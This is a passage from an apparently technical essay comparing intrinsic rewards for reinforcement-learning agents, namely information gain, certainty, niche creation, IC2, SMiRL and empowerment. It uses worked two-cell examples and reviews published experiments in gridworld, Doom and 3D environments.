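| leaves the object alone | 0.1 | 0.469 bits | 0 | 0.469 bits | 0 |
| freezes it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| makes it switch every time | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stirs it | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

If the object is equally likely to start in either cell, the agent gains 1 bit from its first look, whatever happens later. Over 100 looks, an agent that freezes the object right after the first look gains only that 1 bit. An agent that only watches expects to gain 47.4 bits, and one that stirs before every look expects to gain 100. The third row shows that movement alone adds no information. An object that switches cells every time moves the most, but after the first look the agent always knows where it will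 be.

The last column gives the reward for the whole change in entropy. It is zero in every row because the agent is certain at the end of each step and was certain at the end of the previous one.

The agent in the room of dots could rarely see both dots, and one might expect this to make freezing more attractive. With state information gain it does the opposite, because an object that the agent has not seen for a while is worth more when it looks again:

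| Steps since the last look | Chance that the object is in the other cell | Gain from looking now | Gain per step if there is nothing else to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.469 bits | 0.469 bits |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.680 bits | 0.340 bits |
| 3 | 0.244 | 0.802 bits | 0.267 bits |
| 4 | 0.295 | 0.875 bits | 0.219 bits |

With a single object, looking away reduces the agent's total reward. But suppose there are two such objects that move independently, and the agent can see only one at a time. If it alternates, it sees each object every two steps and earns 0.680 bits per step, against 0.469 for staring at one. Looking twice at one object for every look at the other earns 0.650. Rotating among four objects earns 0.875, and with many objects the reward approaches 1 bit per step. Freezing one of two objects would therefore cut the agent's reward from 0.680 to 0.469 bits per step, and freezing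 both would cut it to zero. An agent that can see less of the room at once loses more reward by freezing objects.

These numbers use the definition of state information gain given earlier. Rhinehart and colleagues print a slightly different formula, which compares the updated belief with the prediction from each possible previous state in turn and averages the results. The two formulas agree if the agent knew the previous state, but otherwise theirs gives a larger value. Taken literally, it would give an agent that never looks in the two-cell world a reward of 0.737 bits per step. In the network they describe, however, the prediction comes from the whole history of observations, so the reward their agent received should be close to the one used here.

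### From watching to stirring

In the two-cell example, the agent's expected surprise at each look equals the 0.469 bits it gains. The two are equal for any object the agent sees without error, because its expected surprise then contains no irreducible noise. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) uses this to simplify measurement planning. When the state fully determines each result, the most informative measurement is the one whose result is hardest to predict. An agent rewarded for information gain therefore has the same objective as one rewarded for surprise when the object is clearly visible and the model tracks its position.

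Such an agent therefore has no general preference for leaving things alone. In the room of dots, it could move, wait or freeze a dot, and only freezing changed how a dot moved. Leaving the dots alone was the best it could do with those actions. If it could have made the dots more erratic, it would have had a reason to do so, just as the agent in the two-cell world has a reason to stir.

The reason to stir is weaker if stirring takes up a whole turn in which the agent cannot look. The agent then earns 1 bit every two steps, or 0.5 per step, which is only slightly more than the 0.469 it earns by watching. If the object switched by itself with probability 0.12 instead of 0.1, the agent would earn 0.529 bits per step by watching and would not stir. Stirring is also worthless if the agent cannot observe the result, because it earns a reward only when an observation removes uncertainty.

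An observation need not remove all of the agent's uncertainty, though. Suppose the agent knows that the object is on the left but must now rely on the witness who is right nine times in ten. If it leaves the object alone for one step and then asks, it expects to gain 0.211 bits and to be left with 0.258 bits of uncertainty. If it stirs first, it expects to gain 0.531 bits and to be left with 0.469. Stirring earns more than twice the reward but leaves the agent less certain about where the object is. Rhinehart and colleagues write that an agent rewarded for information gain may cause chaotic events whose outcomes it only partly understands, and so gain more information than it would by standing still, even as it becomes less certain.

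### When gaining information is the same as being certain

That remark seems hard to reconcile with another passage in the same paper. Rhinehart and colleagues write that taking actions to minimize the entropy of the belief is equivalent to maximizing the expected information gain about the state. A few pages later, they define an information-gain reward and a separate certainty reward, which equals minus the entropy of the current belief, and train a different agent on each. If the two goals were equivalent, we would have no reason to expect the agents to behave differently.

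They cite Aoki, Bagchi and colleagues (2011), *A theoretical look at information-driven sensor management criteria*, for the equivalence. Sensor management means deciding which sensor to use next, or where to point it. Aoki and colleagues state that using the KL divergence is exactly the same as using entropy "for sensor management purposes", and the result depends on that qualification.

For an action a, the expected information gain is

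H(b⁻ₐ) − E[H(b′ₐ)]

where b⁻ₐ is the predictive belief after the action and b′ₐ the updated belief after the look. If the action only selects a sensor, it has no influence on where things are, so the first term is the same for every action. The action with the largest gain is then the one that leaves the least uncertainty. If the action can move things, the first term varies too, and the agent can increase its gain by making the world less predictable before it looks. *Gauss--Hermite Quadrature for Gaussian-Mixture Entropy with an Action-Space Hermite Surrogate* (2026) states the condition openly. Its method assumes that sensing does not alter the predicted distribution of the state, and if the action does affect how the state changes, the calculation has to use a separate prediction for each action.

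Satsangi and colleagues studied a clear case of pure sensing, in which the agent's choices had no effect on how people moved. They used four hours of recordings of people walking through a shopping mall. At each step, the agent chose one of ten cameras, received a noisy report of a person's position if the person was in view, and had to say where the person was on a 50-by-50 grid.

Satsangi and colleagues' agent earned 1 point for each correct prediction and 0 otherwise. This reward was a substitute for minus the entropy of the belief, so the agent did not have to compute entropies. Both quantities are highest when the agent is certain and lowest when every answer is equally likely. The researchers proved a limit on how much the two can differ, after a constant shift, but the limit is loose. For a coordinate with 50 possible values, it is about 4.3 bits, while the entropy cannot exceed 5.6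 bits. The experiment is better evidence that the substitute works. On 500 test tracks, the agents trained this way located people more accurately than agents that picked cameras at random or tried only to keep the person in view.

Even when the agent's actions only sense the world, information gain and the certainty reward are equivalent only for the next choice. Suppose the agent can see one of two objects at a time, a fast one that switches cells with probability 0.5 and a slow one that switches with probability 0.1. Staring at the fast object gives 1 bit of information per step, and no look at the slow one can give more. But the agent then loses track of the slow object and is left with 1 bit of uncertainty after every look. If it alternates, it gains only 0.84 bits per step but is left with 0.73 on average. Over a long run, staring therefore earns more under information gain, and alternating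 earns more under the certainty reward. The agent's predictive belief at each step depends on where it looked before, so it can choose looks that leave it more uncertainty to remove later. An agent that thinks only one step ahead would stare at the fast object under either reward.

A version for many steps does hold if the designer measures information once, from a fixed starting point. *Information Acquisition with Sensing Robots* (2013) plans paths for robots that track a moving target, and evaluates them by how much all the robots' measurements together reveal about the target's final position. The target moves independently of the robots, so their paths don't affect how uncertain its final position would be without any measurements. The path that yields the most information therefore also leaves the least final uncertainty.

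When actions can change the world, seeking information can conflict with seeking certainty. Suppose there are two of the slow objects and an agent can see only one at a time. An agent that alternates between them gains 0.680 bits per step and is always 0.469 bits uncertain about the object it is not looking at. An agent that has found both objects and frozen them gains no information and has no uncertainty. The alternating agent therefore scores higher on state information gain but lower on the certainty reward.

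The certainty reward encourages more than observation only when the agent can influence what it is uncertain about, as it could in the room with the dots. Rhinehart and colleagues come close to this condition in their discussion. They say that the reward reduces to active state estimation, meaning the mere collection of informative observations, unless the environment contains sources of uncertainty outside the robot's own state. The mall contains such sources, because it is full of people who move unpredictably, but an agent that can only switch between cameras cannot make them more predictable. It can only become more certain by observing them well.

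## The experiments in which agents watched but did not interfere

The agent that switched between cameras in the shopping mall could only watch, but Rhinehart and colleagues gave their agents an action that stops a moving object by freezing or shooting it. They trained agents in the same worlds with different intrinsic rewards, including state information gain, and measured how much each agent saw of the moving objects and how many it stopped.

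### One world model, two policies

The agent knows nothing about its world at the start and receives only images. Its world model condenses what it has seen into 16 variables, each with 16 possible values, so the entropy of the agent's belief about them cannot exceed 64 bits. Nobody assigns these variables a meaning. If one comes to represent the position of a dot, that is because doing so was useful in training.

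As in DreamerV3, one network predicts the variables after each action, another corrects the prediction using the new image, and a third reconstructs the image. The two training penalties, for reconstruction errors and for the gap between prediction and correction, have equal weight here.

A model that has never been trained on moving dots has no uncertainty about them, so the agent could earn no reward by finding them. To avoid this, Rhinehart and colleagues train a separate exploration policy solely to collect useful data. Its reward is the disagreement among seven versions of the model's transition network, measured by the variance of the log probabilities they assign to the next hidden state. This reward approximates model information gain and leads the exploration policy to places where the model has not yet learned the environment's dynamics.

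Training repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. The exploration policy and the control policy each play 20 episodes, and all the data go into a shared store.
2. The world model trains on the store.
3. The exploration policy trains on its own new episodes, with disagreement as its reward.
4. The control policy trains on its own new episodes, with whichever intrinsic reward the researchers are testing.

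The reported behaviour is that of the control policy, which takes the belief as input rather than the image and never trains on the explorer's episodes. Training the policy does not change the world model's weights. Rhinehart and colleagues made this choice for simplicity, but it also makes the results easier to interpret, because training could otherwise have raised the information gain by changing the model directly instead of the agent's actions.

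For the information-gain agent, the reward at step t is

rₜ = E over zₜ₋₁ of KL( qₜ(zₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) )

Here z is the model's version of the hidden state, a is the action, qₜ is the belief after the new image, and p is the learned prediction from a single previous state. E averages over the previous states, weighted by the agent's last belief. This reward differs slightly from the textbook quantity because it conditions on the previous state, but the two hardly differ for an object that stays in view.

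### Dots, monsters and a box

The world with the dots is called TwoRoom because a wall divides it into a "busy" room, which contains the dots, and an empty "dark" room. It comes in two sizes. The other worlds are an arena from a research version of the shooting game *Doom* and a simulated 3D room.

| World | Moving objects | What the agent sees | Actions | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
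| TwoRoom, 5 by 5 cells | 2 dots | 3 by 3 cells around it | move in four directions, freeze, do nothing | 100 |
| Large TwoRoom, 15 by 15 cells | 5 dots | 5 by 5 cells around it | the same | 100 |
| *Doom*, circular arena | approaching monsters | the part of the arena it faces | turn left, turn right, shoot | 500 |
| 3D room | 1 bouncing box | the part of the room it faces | turn 20° left or right, go forward or back, freeze | 150 |

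The agent in the *Doom* arena can only rotate in place. In the 3D room, the agent must be near the box to freeze it, but can also restrict the box's movement by standing in its way.

Visibility is the average share of dots in view, the share of time the box is in view, or the average number of monsters in view. Control is the share of dots frozen, the share of time the box is captured, or the number of monsters killed by the end of the episode. Both measures are needed to distinguish an agent that watches the dots from one that hides in the dark room, since both leave the dots unfrozen. For the dots and the box, the researchers also computed the visitation entropy of the objects' true positions, which is low if the objects stay in few places. They did not use any of these measures in the intrinsic rewards.

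Rhinehart and colleagues evaluated each method after 5 million steps in the environment. They trained three agents per method from different random seeds and ran each for 50 episodes, a total of 150 per method. For comparison, they ran a policy that picks actions at random and an "oracle" that approximates the best achievable control. In TwoRoom and the 3D room, the oracle is a script that is given the location of everything and freezes the nearest moving object. In *Doom*, it is a network trained on the game's own score.

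### What the information-gain agent did

The averages that Rhinehart and colleagues report are as follows:

| World | Measure | Random policy | Information-gain agent | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | Dots in view | 28% | 55% | 91% |
| | Dots frozen | 61% | 0% | 98% |
| Large TwoRoom | Dots in view | 14% | 23% | 46% |
| | Dots frozen | 27% | 26% | 89% |
| *Doom* | Monsters in view | 0.90 | 1.15 | 0.80 |
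| | Monsters killed | 14.2 | 0.2 | 28.0 |
| 3D room | Time the box is in view | 16% | 54% | 96% |
| | Time the box is captured | 54% | 57% | 95% |

In the small TwoRoom, the information-gain agent had 1.1 of the two dots in view on average and froze almost none. The random policy, which chooses the freeze action one step in six, froze 61% of the dots. An agent with no reason to prefer moving dots would probably also have frozen some by accident. Since a new policy acts more or less at random, the information-gain agent presumably froze many dots early in training and then learned not to. This fits the reward, because a frozen dot yields none once the agent has located it.

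The *Doom* agent killed one monster every five episodes, while the random policy killed about 14 per episode. The agent's average game score was also lower, at about 1,929 compared with 2,114. It turned until a nearby monster came into view, then swung the camera back and forth with the monster in the middle. The agent cannot choose to do nothing in this arena, so alternating between left and right turns is the closest it can come to watching without firing.

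Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that the agent keeps a close monster in view because it is a large visual stimulus whose random motion is hard for the model to predict. Size matters because training adds up the squared reconstruction error over all the pixels, so encoding an object's movements reduces the error more when the object fills much of the picture. A distant monster that moves just as randomly may therefore earn the agent less reward.

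The results are less clear in the other two worlds, the large TwoRoom and the 3D room. Rhinehart and colleagues write that the agent generally seeks out and observes the moving objects but does not interfere with them. In these two worlds, however, it stopped objects about as often as the random policy did, although it saw more of them, especially of the box.

Some details suggest that the information-gain agent interfered less than these averages imply. In the large TwoRoom, it had more dots in view than the random policy, and so more chances to freeze them, but it did not freeze more of them. In the 3D room, a box counts as captured when it bounces back and forth between the agent and a wall, so an agent that follows the box closely could capture it as a side effect. The objects' positions also had higher visitation entropy under the information-gain agent than under the random policy (3.58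 against 3.40 in the large TwoRoom, and 0.97 against 0.12 in the 3D room). The box therefore covered more ground even though the agent captured it slightly more of the time. These details are weaker evidence of non-interference than never pressing the freeze button would be.

Plots of the reward over time help to show why the agents behave as they do. One *Doom* sequence comes from a scenario in which monsters approach along a line, not from the arena in the table. The reward is high when a monster appears nearby and low when a monster disappears after a shot, because the model can then predict the next image. For the 3D room, the plots cover the first 20 steps of selected episodes. In one episode, the agent freezes the box and the reward stays low throughout. In another, the agent moves in to trap the box against a wall, and the reward rises as long as the box is in view and can still move.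 In a third, the agent only turns to look at the box, and the reward stays relatively low. Looking alone evidently does not always produce a high reward, though a few selected episodes cannot establish when it does.

### Few seeds, learned beliefs and missing actions

Three seeds is a small sample, even with 150 episodes, because the 50 episodes from each trained agent all depend on what that agent happened to learn. This matters more for some results than for others. The share of frozen dots cannot be negative, so an average that rounds to 0.00 in the small TwoRoom means that none of the three agents froze more than about 1.5% of the dots. Likewise, none of the *Doom* agents averaged more than about 0.6 kills per episode. The 26% in the large TwoRoom is much harder to interpret, because it could come from three agents that each froze about a quarter of the dots or from one that froze 78%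 and two that froze none.

The worlds are also small. In the 5-by-5 TwoRoom, the agent's view can cover 9 of 25 cells, so a dot is never far away and watching takes little skill. In the large version, the view covers at most 25 of 225 cells, and the agent's visibility advantage over the random policy shrinks from 27 percentage points to 9. An agent rewarded for information gain might watch more there if it were better at finding dots, so the experiment cannot separate the reward's effect from the difficulty of learning.

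The agent watched what its model failed to predict, but the results also leave unclear how much of that failure came from chance and how much from the model. The reward is the gap between the outputs of two networks, and it measures a real gain in information only if both are accurate. When the model mispredicts an object that moves regularly, the next image corrects the agent's belief and the agent earns reward, although nothing random has happened. Rhinehart and colleagues call the monsters' motion stochastic, but they write only that the dots move around and bounce off the walls, not off each other. A dot that travelled in a straight line between walls would be predictable to a good model, and the agent would soon stop earning reward from it.

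In an earlier paper, *World Discovery Models*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Piot and colleagues (2019) directly compared an agent's beliefs with the true state. They trained an extra network to read the objects' true positions from the agent's internal representation, without letting this test influence the agent. Even after an object that bounced in straight lines had left its view, the agent could track it with only a small error. Rhinehart and colleagues report no comparable test, although they acknowledge that their method can work only as well as its model of beliefs.

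The agents' limited actions matter even more for interpreting the results. In the *Doom* arena and the 3D room, as in the room of dots, the agent cannot make an object more erratic, except perhaps by getting in the box's way. An agent that preferred to leave objects alone and an agent that preferred them to be unpredictable would therefore both refrain from freezing and shooting.

One of the worlds that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested does contain such an action. It is a maze whose last room holds an object that stays still until the agent tries to step onto it, then jumps to a random place. The researchers expected this object to remain attractive even after the agent had learned everything else about the maze. In the run they describe, an agent rewarded for a related kind of information gain reached the last room and chased the object, making it jump, until it got stuck in a corner.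 The agent then went back to look for an object it had missed. This is only one run, but it fits the prediction that such an agent will disturb its surroundings when it can.

### Related experiments up to 2026

No one appears to have published a replication of the information-gain agent's behaviour in TwoRoom, the *Doom* arena or the 3D room, but several later experiments test parts of the finding with other rewards or in other worlds.

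*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) has the closest result on agents' attraction to random movement. It trained an agent with a Dreamer world model, from the same family as DreamerV3, in deterministic worlds and in partly random ones, where walls or balls that blocked the path moved unpredictably. A reward for information gain improved exploration in the deterministic worlds but worked badly in the random ones, where the agent fixated on the moving walls instead of exploring. This attraction therefore does not depend on the particular model or images that Rhinehart and colleagues used.

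*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in a world called Butterflies, where an agent can catch butterflies that move at random. The agent sees the whole map, so it can observe the butterflies without following them. One agent was rewarded for surprise, measured by how improbable the current state was given the average of the states so far in the episode. Over five seeds, it learned to avoid catching butterflies. On the small 10-by-10 map, even a random policy catches most of them, so this agent's avoidance resembles the behavior of the agent in the small TwoRoom, which froze far fewer dots than chance would have.

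Hugessen and colleagues used a different reward and did not rerun the information-gain agent. Their reward compares the current state with the episode's average rather than with a prediction of the next state. A butterfly that flew all over the map in a regular pattern could earn the agent this reward, but it would yield no state information gain to an agent that knew the pattern.

In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) trained further agents on the small Butterflies map, with 15 seeds and 250,000 steps each. An agent rewarded for disagreement between several models, much like the 2021 exploration policy, caught 1.72 butterflies per episode, fewer than a random walker's 2.29. But an agent rewarded by random network distillation, a novelty measure based on imitating a fixed random network, caught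 3.26, so not every curiosity reward leads an agent to leave moving objects alone. The disagreement agent's low score is also hard to attribute to an attraction to randomness, since models that have all learned the same noise should agree about it.

Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2021) report contrary evidence in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*. Like Rhinehart and colleagues, they rewarded an agent for changes of belief in a learned internal space, but their method seemed resilient to random transitions. They describe that space as representing the agent's understanding of the world's dynamics. If it holds mainly information about those dynamics and little about where things currently are, a random movement would change the belief very little.

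The 2019 experiments of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show how sensitive watching is to the definition of information gain. Their reward measures how much the latest observation improves the prediction of what the agent will see H steps later. For the object in two cells, constant watching would earn 0.211 bits per step under this reward with H = 1, compared with 0.469 bits under state information gain. With H = 4 it would earn only 0.046 bits, because the latest observation hardly improves the prediction of where the object will be four steps later.

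Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues put a randomly moving object in one room and a motionless object in another, and let the agent explore for 400 steps per episode. The table shows the average number of steps the agent had each object in view.

| Steps ahead (H) | Wandering object in view | Motionless object in view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 356 | 0 |
| 2 | 351 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 291 |

With the shorter horizons, the agent spent nearly the whole episode watching the wandering object and almost never found the other one. With H = 4, it ignored the wandering object.

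Another test used an object that jumped to a random cell of its room at every step. Its current position does not help predict its next one, so the 2019 reward for watching it is zero, and the agent with H = 4 had it in view for only 1.4 steps per episode. State information gain would give a high reward for watching this object. The room has 48 cells, so an agent that could see the whole room and stored the object's position would earn log₂ 48, or about 5.6 bits, each time it looked.

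## Rewards that lead an agent to control what it could watch

Rhinehart and colleagues trained the information-gain agent mainly for comparison. They wanted an agent that finds the moving objects in its world and then stops them. Their cartoon of the idea shows an agent outdoors that searches for a goat that has wandered out of view, builds a fence around it, and finally builds a house, where the weather changes less. Searching removes the agent's uncertainty about the goat, and the fence keeps the agent from becoming uncertain again. With state information gain, the agent earns reward only for the search. The other rewards in the 2021 experiments can give an agent a reason to build the fence, but one of them gives it no reason to look for the goat.

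### Certainty, niche creation and IC2

Let bₜ be the agent's belief after its look at step t, and let b̄ be the average of its beliefs over the whole episode. If the agent saw an object on the left for half of the episode and on the right for the other half, b̄ gives each side a probability of one half. Three of the rewards are then:

Certainty = −H(bₜ)

Niche creation = Σₛ bₜ(s) log₂ b̄(s)

IC2 = −KL(bₜ‖b̄)

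All three rewards are at most zero, so they work as penalties. The certainty reward penalizes an agent for not knowing the current state. The niche-creation reward penalizes it for believing the world is in a state that has been rare during the episode, which favours a small set of recurring conditions (a niche). IC2, the main method of the 2021 paper, penalizes beliefs that differ from the average belief. A fourth reward adds niche creation to state information gain.

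The formulas are closely related. Since log₂ b̄ equals log₂ bₜ plus log₂(b̄/bₜ), the following holds at every step:

Niche creation = certainty + IC2

Over a whole episode, the beliefs bₜ average to b̄, so the niche-creation penalty averages to −Σ b̄(s) log₂ b̄(s), the entropy of b̄. This is the visitation entropy as far as the agent can estimate it, because the agent has to use its beliefs in place of the true states. Averaging all three terms therefore gives

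visitation entropy = average belief entropy + average IC2 penalty

The first term on the right is the agent's uncertainty at a typical moment, and the second measures how much its beliefs change during the episode. The certainty reward targets the first, IC2 targets the second, and niche creation targets both.

### Scoring the choices in the two-cell example

These rewards differ for the object that switches between two cells with probability 0.1. The table gives the average reward per step, in bits, over a long episode for an agent that sees the object without error whenever it looks.

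| The agent | Certainty | IC2 | Niche creation | State information gain | Niche creation + information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hides and never looks | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| watches at every step | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.469 | −0.531 |
| looks once and freezes the object | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| makes it switch at every step | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| stirs it before every look | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

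Niche creation is the only reward under which freezing scores better than both hiding and watching. An agent that hides is always 1 bit uncertain about the object's position, and one that watches sees the object in each cell half of the time, so both have a visitation entropy of 1 bit.

Adding information gain to the niche-creation reward makes stirring an object as rewarding as freezing it. For an object in plain view, the combined reward is the negative of the information that the object's current position gives about its next one. That information is zero if the object never moves, because there is nothing left to learn, and also zero if the object lands in a random cell every time. Regular movement earns the lowest reward because the current position then helps predict the next one. No agent in the 2021 experiments could stir objects.

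The certainty reward gives the same score to every agent that looks. An agent with a single object in view always knows where the object is, so it has no reason to freeze the object. Rhinehart and colleagues likewise describe this reward as agnostic to predictable changes.

That changes when the agent cannot watch every object at once. With two such objects and a view of only one at a time, an agent that alternates between them earns −0.469 per step and one that has frozen both earns zero, as in the earlier comparison with information gain. But an agent that freezes one object and watches the other also earns zero. The certainty reward thus gives an agent a reason to stop only the objects it cannot keep in view. Niche creation gives it a reason to stop both, since a single moving object still lowers the reward by 1 bit per step.

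### IC2 and the agent that never finds out

Under IC2, an agent that hides does as well as one that finds the object and freezes it, because the penalty measures only changes in belief. An agent that never looks believes at every step that the object is equally likely to be in either cell. Its visitation entropy and average belief entropy are both 1 bit, so the penalty, which is the difference between them, is zero. The penalty is also zero once an agent has frozen the object and knows where it is.

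Hiding is even slightly better, because learning something also changes the agent's beliefs. An agent that is ignorant for one step and then certain for 99 steps, with the object frozen, receives a total IC2 penalty of about 3.5 bits, while an agent that never looks receives none.

The IC2 reward does not fit the aim Rhinehart and colleagues state for it, which is to minimize visitation entropy. The niche creation reward does that, but IC2 also subtracts the average belief entropy, so an agent can lower its penalty either by making the world more stable or by knowing less about it. The two rewards agree for an agent that always knows the state, because its belief entropy is zero. They differ when the agent cannot see parts of the world, which is the case the method is meant for.

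The actual agent cannot know its later beliefs, so it compares each belief with the average so far. This makes the identity only approximate, although in the two-cell world the error per step shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer. Also, the aim as Rhinehart and colleagues write it averages over many episodes, while their rewards average within one. If the agent freezes an object on the left in half of all episodes and on the right in the others, the object's visitation entropy is 1 bit by the first measure and 0 by the second. The agent can therefore freeze objects wherever it finds them.

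Rhinehart and colleagues interpret the extra term more favourably. IC2 equals niche creation plus the entropy of the current belief, and they treat that entropy as a bonus that encourages the agent to explore and perhaps find a broader niche. But an agent can become uncertain either by venturing into unfamiliar places or by ceasing to look, and the formula rewards the uncertainty in the same way in both cases.

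### How the agents behaved

In the experiments, the IC2 agent found the dots and stopped them, and it shot the monsters in the *Doom* arena rather than hiding. Rhinehart and colleagues report that IC2 and the sum of niche creation and information gain gave the best control across their worlds, approaching expert level in several.

The *Doom* arena shows the differences between the rewards most clearly:

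- The IC2 agent usually kept turning in one direction and reliably shot the monsters it met.
- The niche-creation agent shot the monsters it could see at the start, then alternated between left and right turns so that it kept facing the part of the arena it had just cleared.
- The certainty agent behaved much like the niche-creation agent, but killed fewer monsters and had more of them in view.
- The agent with the summed reward behaved like the information-gain agent, which kept a nearby monster in view instead of shooting it.

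The last observation fits poorly with the claim that the summed reward produced a high degree of control in every world. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that the information-gain term outweighed the niche-creation term in *Doom*. The niche-creation agent combined control with hiding. It removed the monsters in front of it and then avoided seeing the rest.

In the 3D room, the IC2 agent tended to walk up to the bouncing box and freeze it. The agent with the summed reward instead pinned the box against a wall, where it kept bouncing between the wall and the agent at every step. A box pinned this way counts as captured, and this agent scored slightly higher on capture than the IC2 agent, but the box's position had higher visitation entropy. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that the agent left the box some movement because that movement earned it information gain.

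That explanation works only if the agent could not fully predict the bouncing. An object that switches cells at every step yields no information, and in the two-cell example it scores one bit per step less than a frozen object under the summed reward. Either the box bounced irregularly or the world model predicted it badly. The trained agents may also not have discovered that freezing was better, since results with this reward varied more from run to run.

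Plots of the rewards in selected episodes from the same room agree with the two-cell scores. When the agent only turned to look at the box, the certainty reward was relatively high and the others stayed low. When it froze the box, every reward except information gain was high. When it moved to trap the box, niche creation and IC2 fell at first and rose only after the box was trapped, so trapping it produces a net gain in these two rewards only if the episode is long enough.

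It remains unexplained why the IC2 agent looked for objects at all, since it would have lost no reward by staying ignorant of them. In *Doom* it could not avoid the monsters, because they approached from all sides and it could not leave its spot. The room of dots does have an empty side room, but the agent's beliefs there may have been less steady than an ideal observer's. The network builds each belief from five sampled guesses about the previous state, so its estimate of where an unseen dot is may keep shifting instead of settling on "anywhere", and IC2 penalizes those shifts. Chance may also have helped, since a policy that acts at random freezes most of the dots in the small room, and a new agent would quickly discover the reward for doing so. Rhinehart and colleagues tested neither possibility.

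### Minimizing surprise in what the agent sees

Niche creation adapts an earlier reward to worlds that the agent sees only in part. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, rewarded an agent for being in states that its recent experience made probable:

SMiRL reward = log p(sₜ)

Here p is a simple probability distribution that the agent fits afresh in each episode to the states it has seen so far. The agent also receives a summary of p as an input, since the same state can earn different rewards depending on what came before. When the agent can see the whole world, niche creation amounts to the same reward.

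The name stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". As in the experiment with the butterflies, surprise is measured relative to the episode's average, so an object that switches cells at every step adds 1 bit of surprise per step even though it is perfectly predictable.

Berseth and colleagues designed SMiRL for what they call unstable environments, where disruptive things happen even if the agent does nothing. In *Tetris*, new blocks keep falling, and an unskilled player's board fills up with ever-changing piles. An agent that keeps the board nearly empty keeps seeing much the same board. After training, the SMiRL agent played *Tetris* almost perfectly and without dying, though it wasn't rewarded for clearing rows or surviving. Agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied piles, and their scores got worse. In a simulation of a humanoid robot sliding towards a cliff,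 the SMiRL agent learned to brace itself against the ground at the edge, while novelty-seeking agents learned to jump off.

Berseth and colleagues measured how unstable a world is by comparing the state entropy of three policies: SMiRL, a novelty-seeking agent and a policy acting at random. In one *Doom* scenario, SMiRL lowered the entropy by 43.1 relative to the random policy, while novelty seeking changed it by 0.3. In the Atari game *Berzerk*, SMiRL lowered it by 2.9 and novelty seeking raised it by 17.2. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly in most Atari games because little happens in them unless the agent causes it.

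A SMiRL agent can accept surprise now to avoid more of it later. In one test, enemies chase the agent through a building with a safe room that they cannot enter. The doors on the way change places each episode, so searching for them is surprising. The agent learned to search anyway and then stayed in the safe room, but only when Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting rarely seen states, because SMiRL alone did not explore enough to reach the room.

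Retreating to a safe room is sensible when an agent is being pursued, but it is a problem when the designer wants the agent to deal with what is outside. Rhinehart and colleagues applied SMiRL to the agent's observations, which is necessary when the agent cannot see the whole state. In the two-cell example, an agent that faces away from the object always sees the same thing, so it earns the maximum reward of zero, just as it would if it had frozen the object. In the 2021 experiments, the SMiRL agents tended to hide from moving objects, often in the empty side room, and did not watch or stop many of them.

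### The dark room

Philosophers and psychologists had already discussed this behaviour as an objection to predictive processing, a theory of the brain that says the mind's basic aim is to minimize errors in predicting its own experience. A dark, silent room is highly predictable, so the theory seems to imply that people should want to sit in one. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debated the objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, and Sun and Firestone (2020) argued in *The Dark Room Problem* that it remains serious.

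Sun and Firestone point out that hunger does not solve the problem, because a person in the room can predict that they will get hungrier, and predicting hunger is not the same as being moved to eat. A better reply is that surprise depends on what an agent already expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) argues that most agents would find it very surprising to be shut in a dark room, because they have innate and learned expectations of a different life. Sun and Firestone accept that this would make people leave, but worry that the theory could explain any behaviour by assuming a matching prediction, for example that people dance because they predict that they will not stand still.

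Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, argue that some predictions about the state of one's own body are inborn and firm enough to work as goals. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent that minimizes prediction error over the long term will be curious and leave the room to learn. Both papers reply to Sun and Firestone, who had doubted that such curiosity explains everything people do, since people also ride rollercoasters and enter unpredictable situations just for the thrill.

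The designer of an artificial agent decides what it expects. A SMiRL agent normally starts each episode with no expectations, so nothing makes an empty room surprising to it. Berseth and colleagues also tried filling the agent's record of past states in advance with pictures of a *Tetris* board they wanted to see, such as a checkerboard, and the agent then tried to build that pattern. Built-in expectations can therefore keep an agent out of the dark room, but they do so by giving it a task.

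### Empowerment rewards influence

Another approach is to reward an agent for being able to affect its world. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the best-known measure of this ability, empowerment, in 2005. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, defines it as

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A;O)

where A is the agent's next action or sequence of actions, O is what it observes afterwards, and the maximum is over all the ways it could choose among its actions. Empowerment is thus the largest amount of information that the agent's actions can carry into its later observations. As mutual information, it can also be written as H(O) − H(O|A). It is high when the agent can bring about many different observations (the first term is large) and can do so reliably (the second is small). Kiefer describes this as a combination of variety and controllability,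 and empowered agents as keeping their options open.

Suppose the agent in the two-cell example can either hold the object in place for one step or push it into the other cell. Its choice determines what it will see, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If it freezes the object permanently, both actions lead to the same observation, and its empowerment over the object falls to zero. Freezing therefore gives the best possible score under niche creation but the worst under empowerment, which rewards a stable world only if the agent could still change it.

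Empowerment also measures what an agent could do, so the agent keeps its 1 bit whether it holds the object still or pushes it back and forth all day. Random movement reduces empowerment if it interferes with the agent's actions. If each push or hold had a one-in-ten chance of leaving the object in the wrong cell, empowerment would fall from 1 bit to 0.53 bits. An agent may therefore have a reason to remove random movement, but only where it affects what the agent can bring about.

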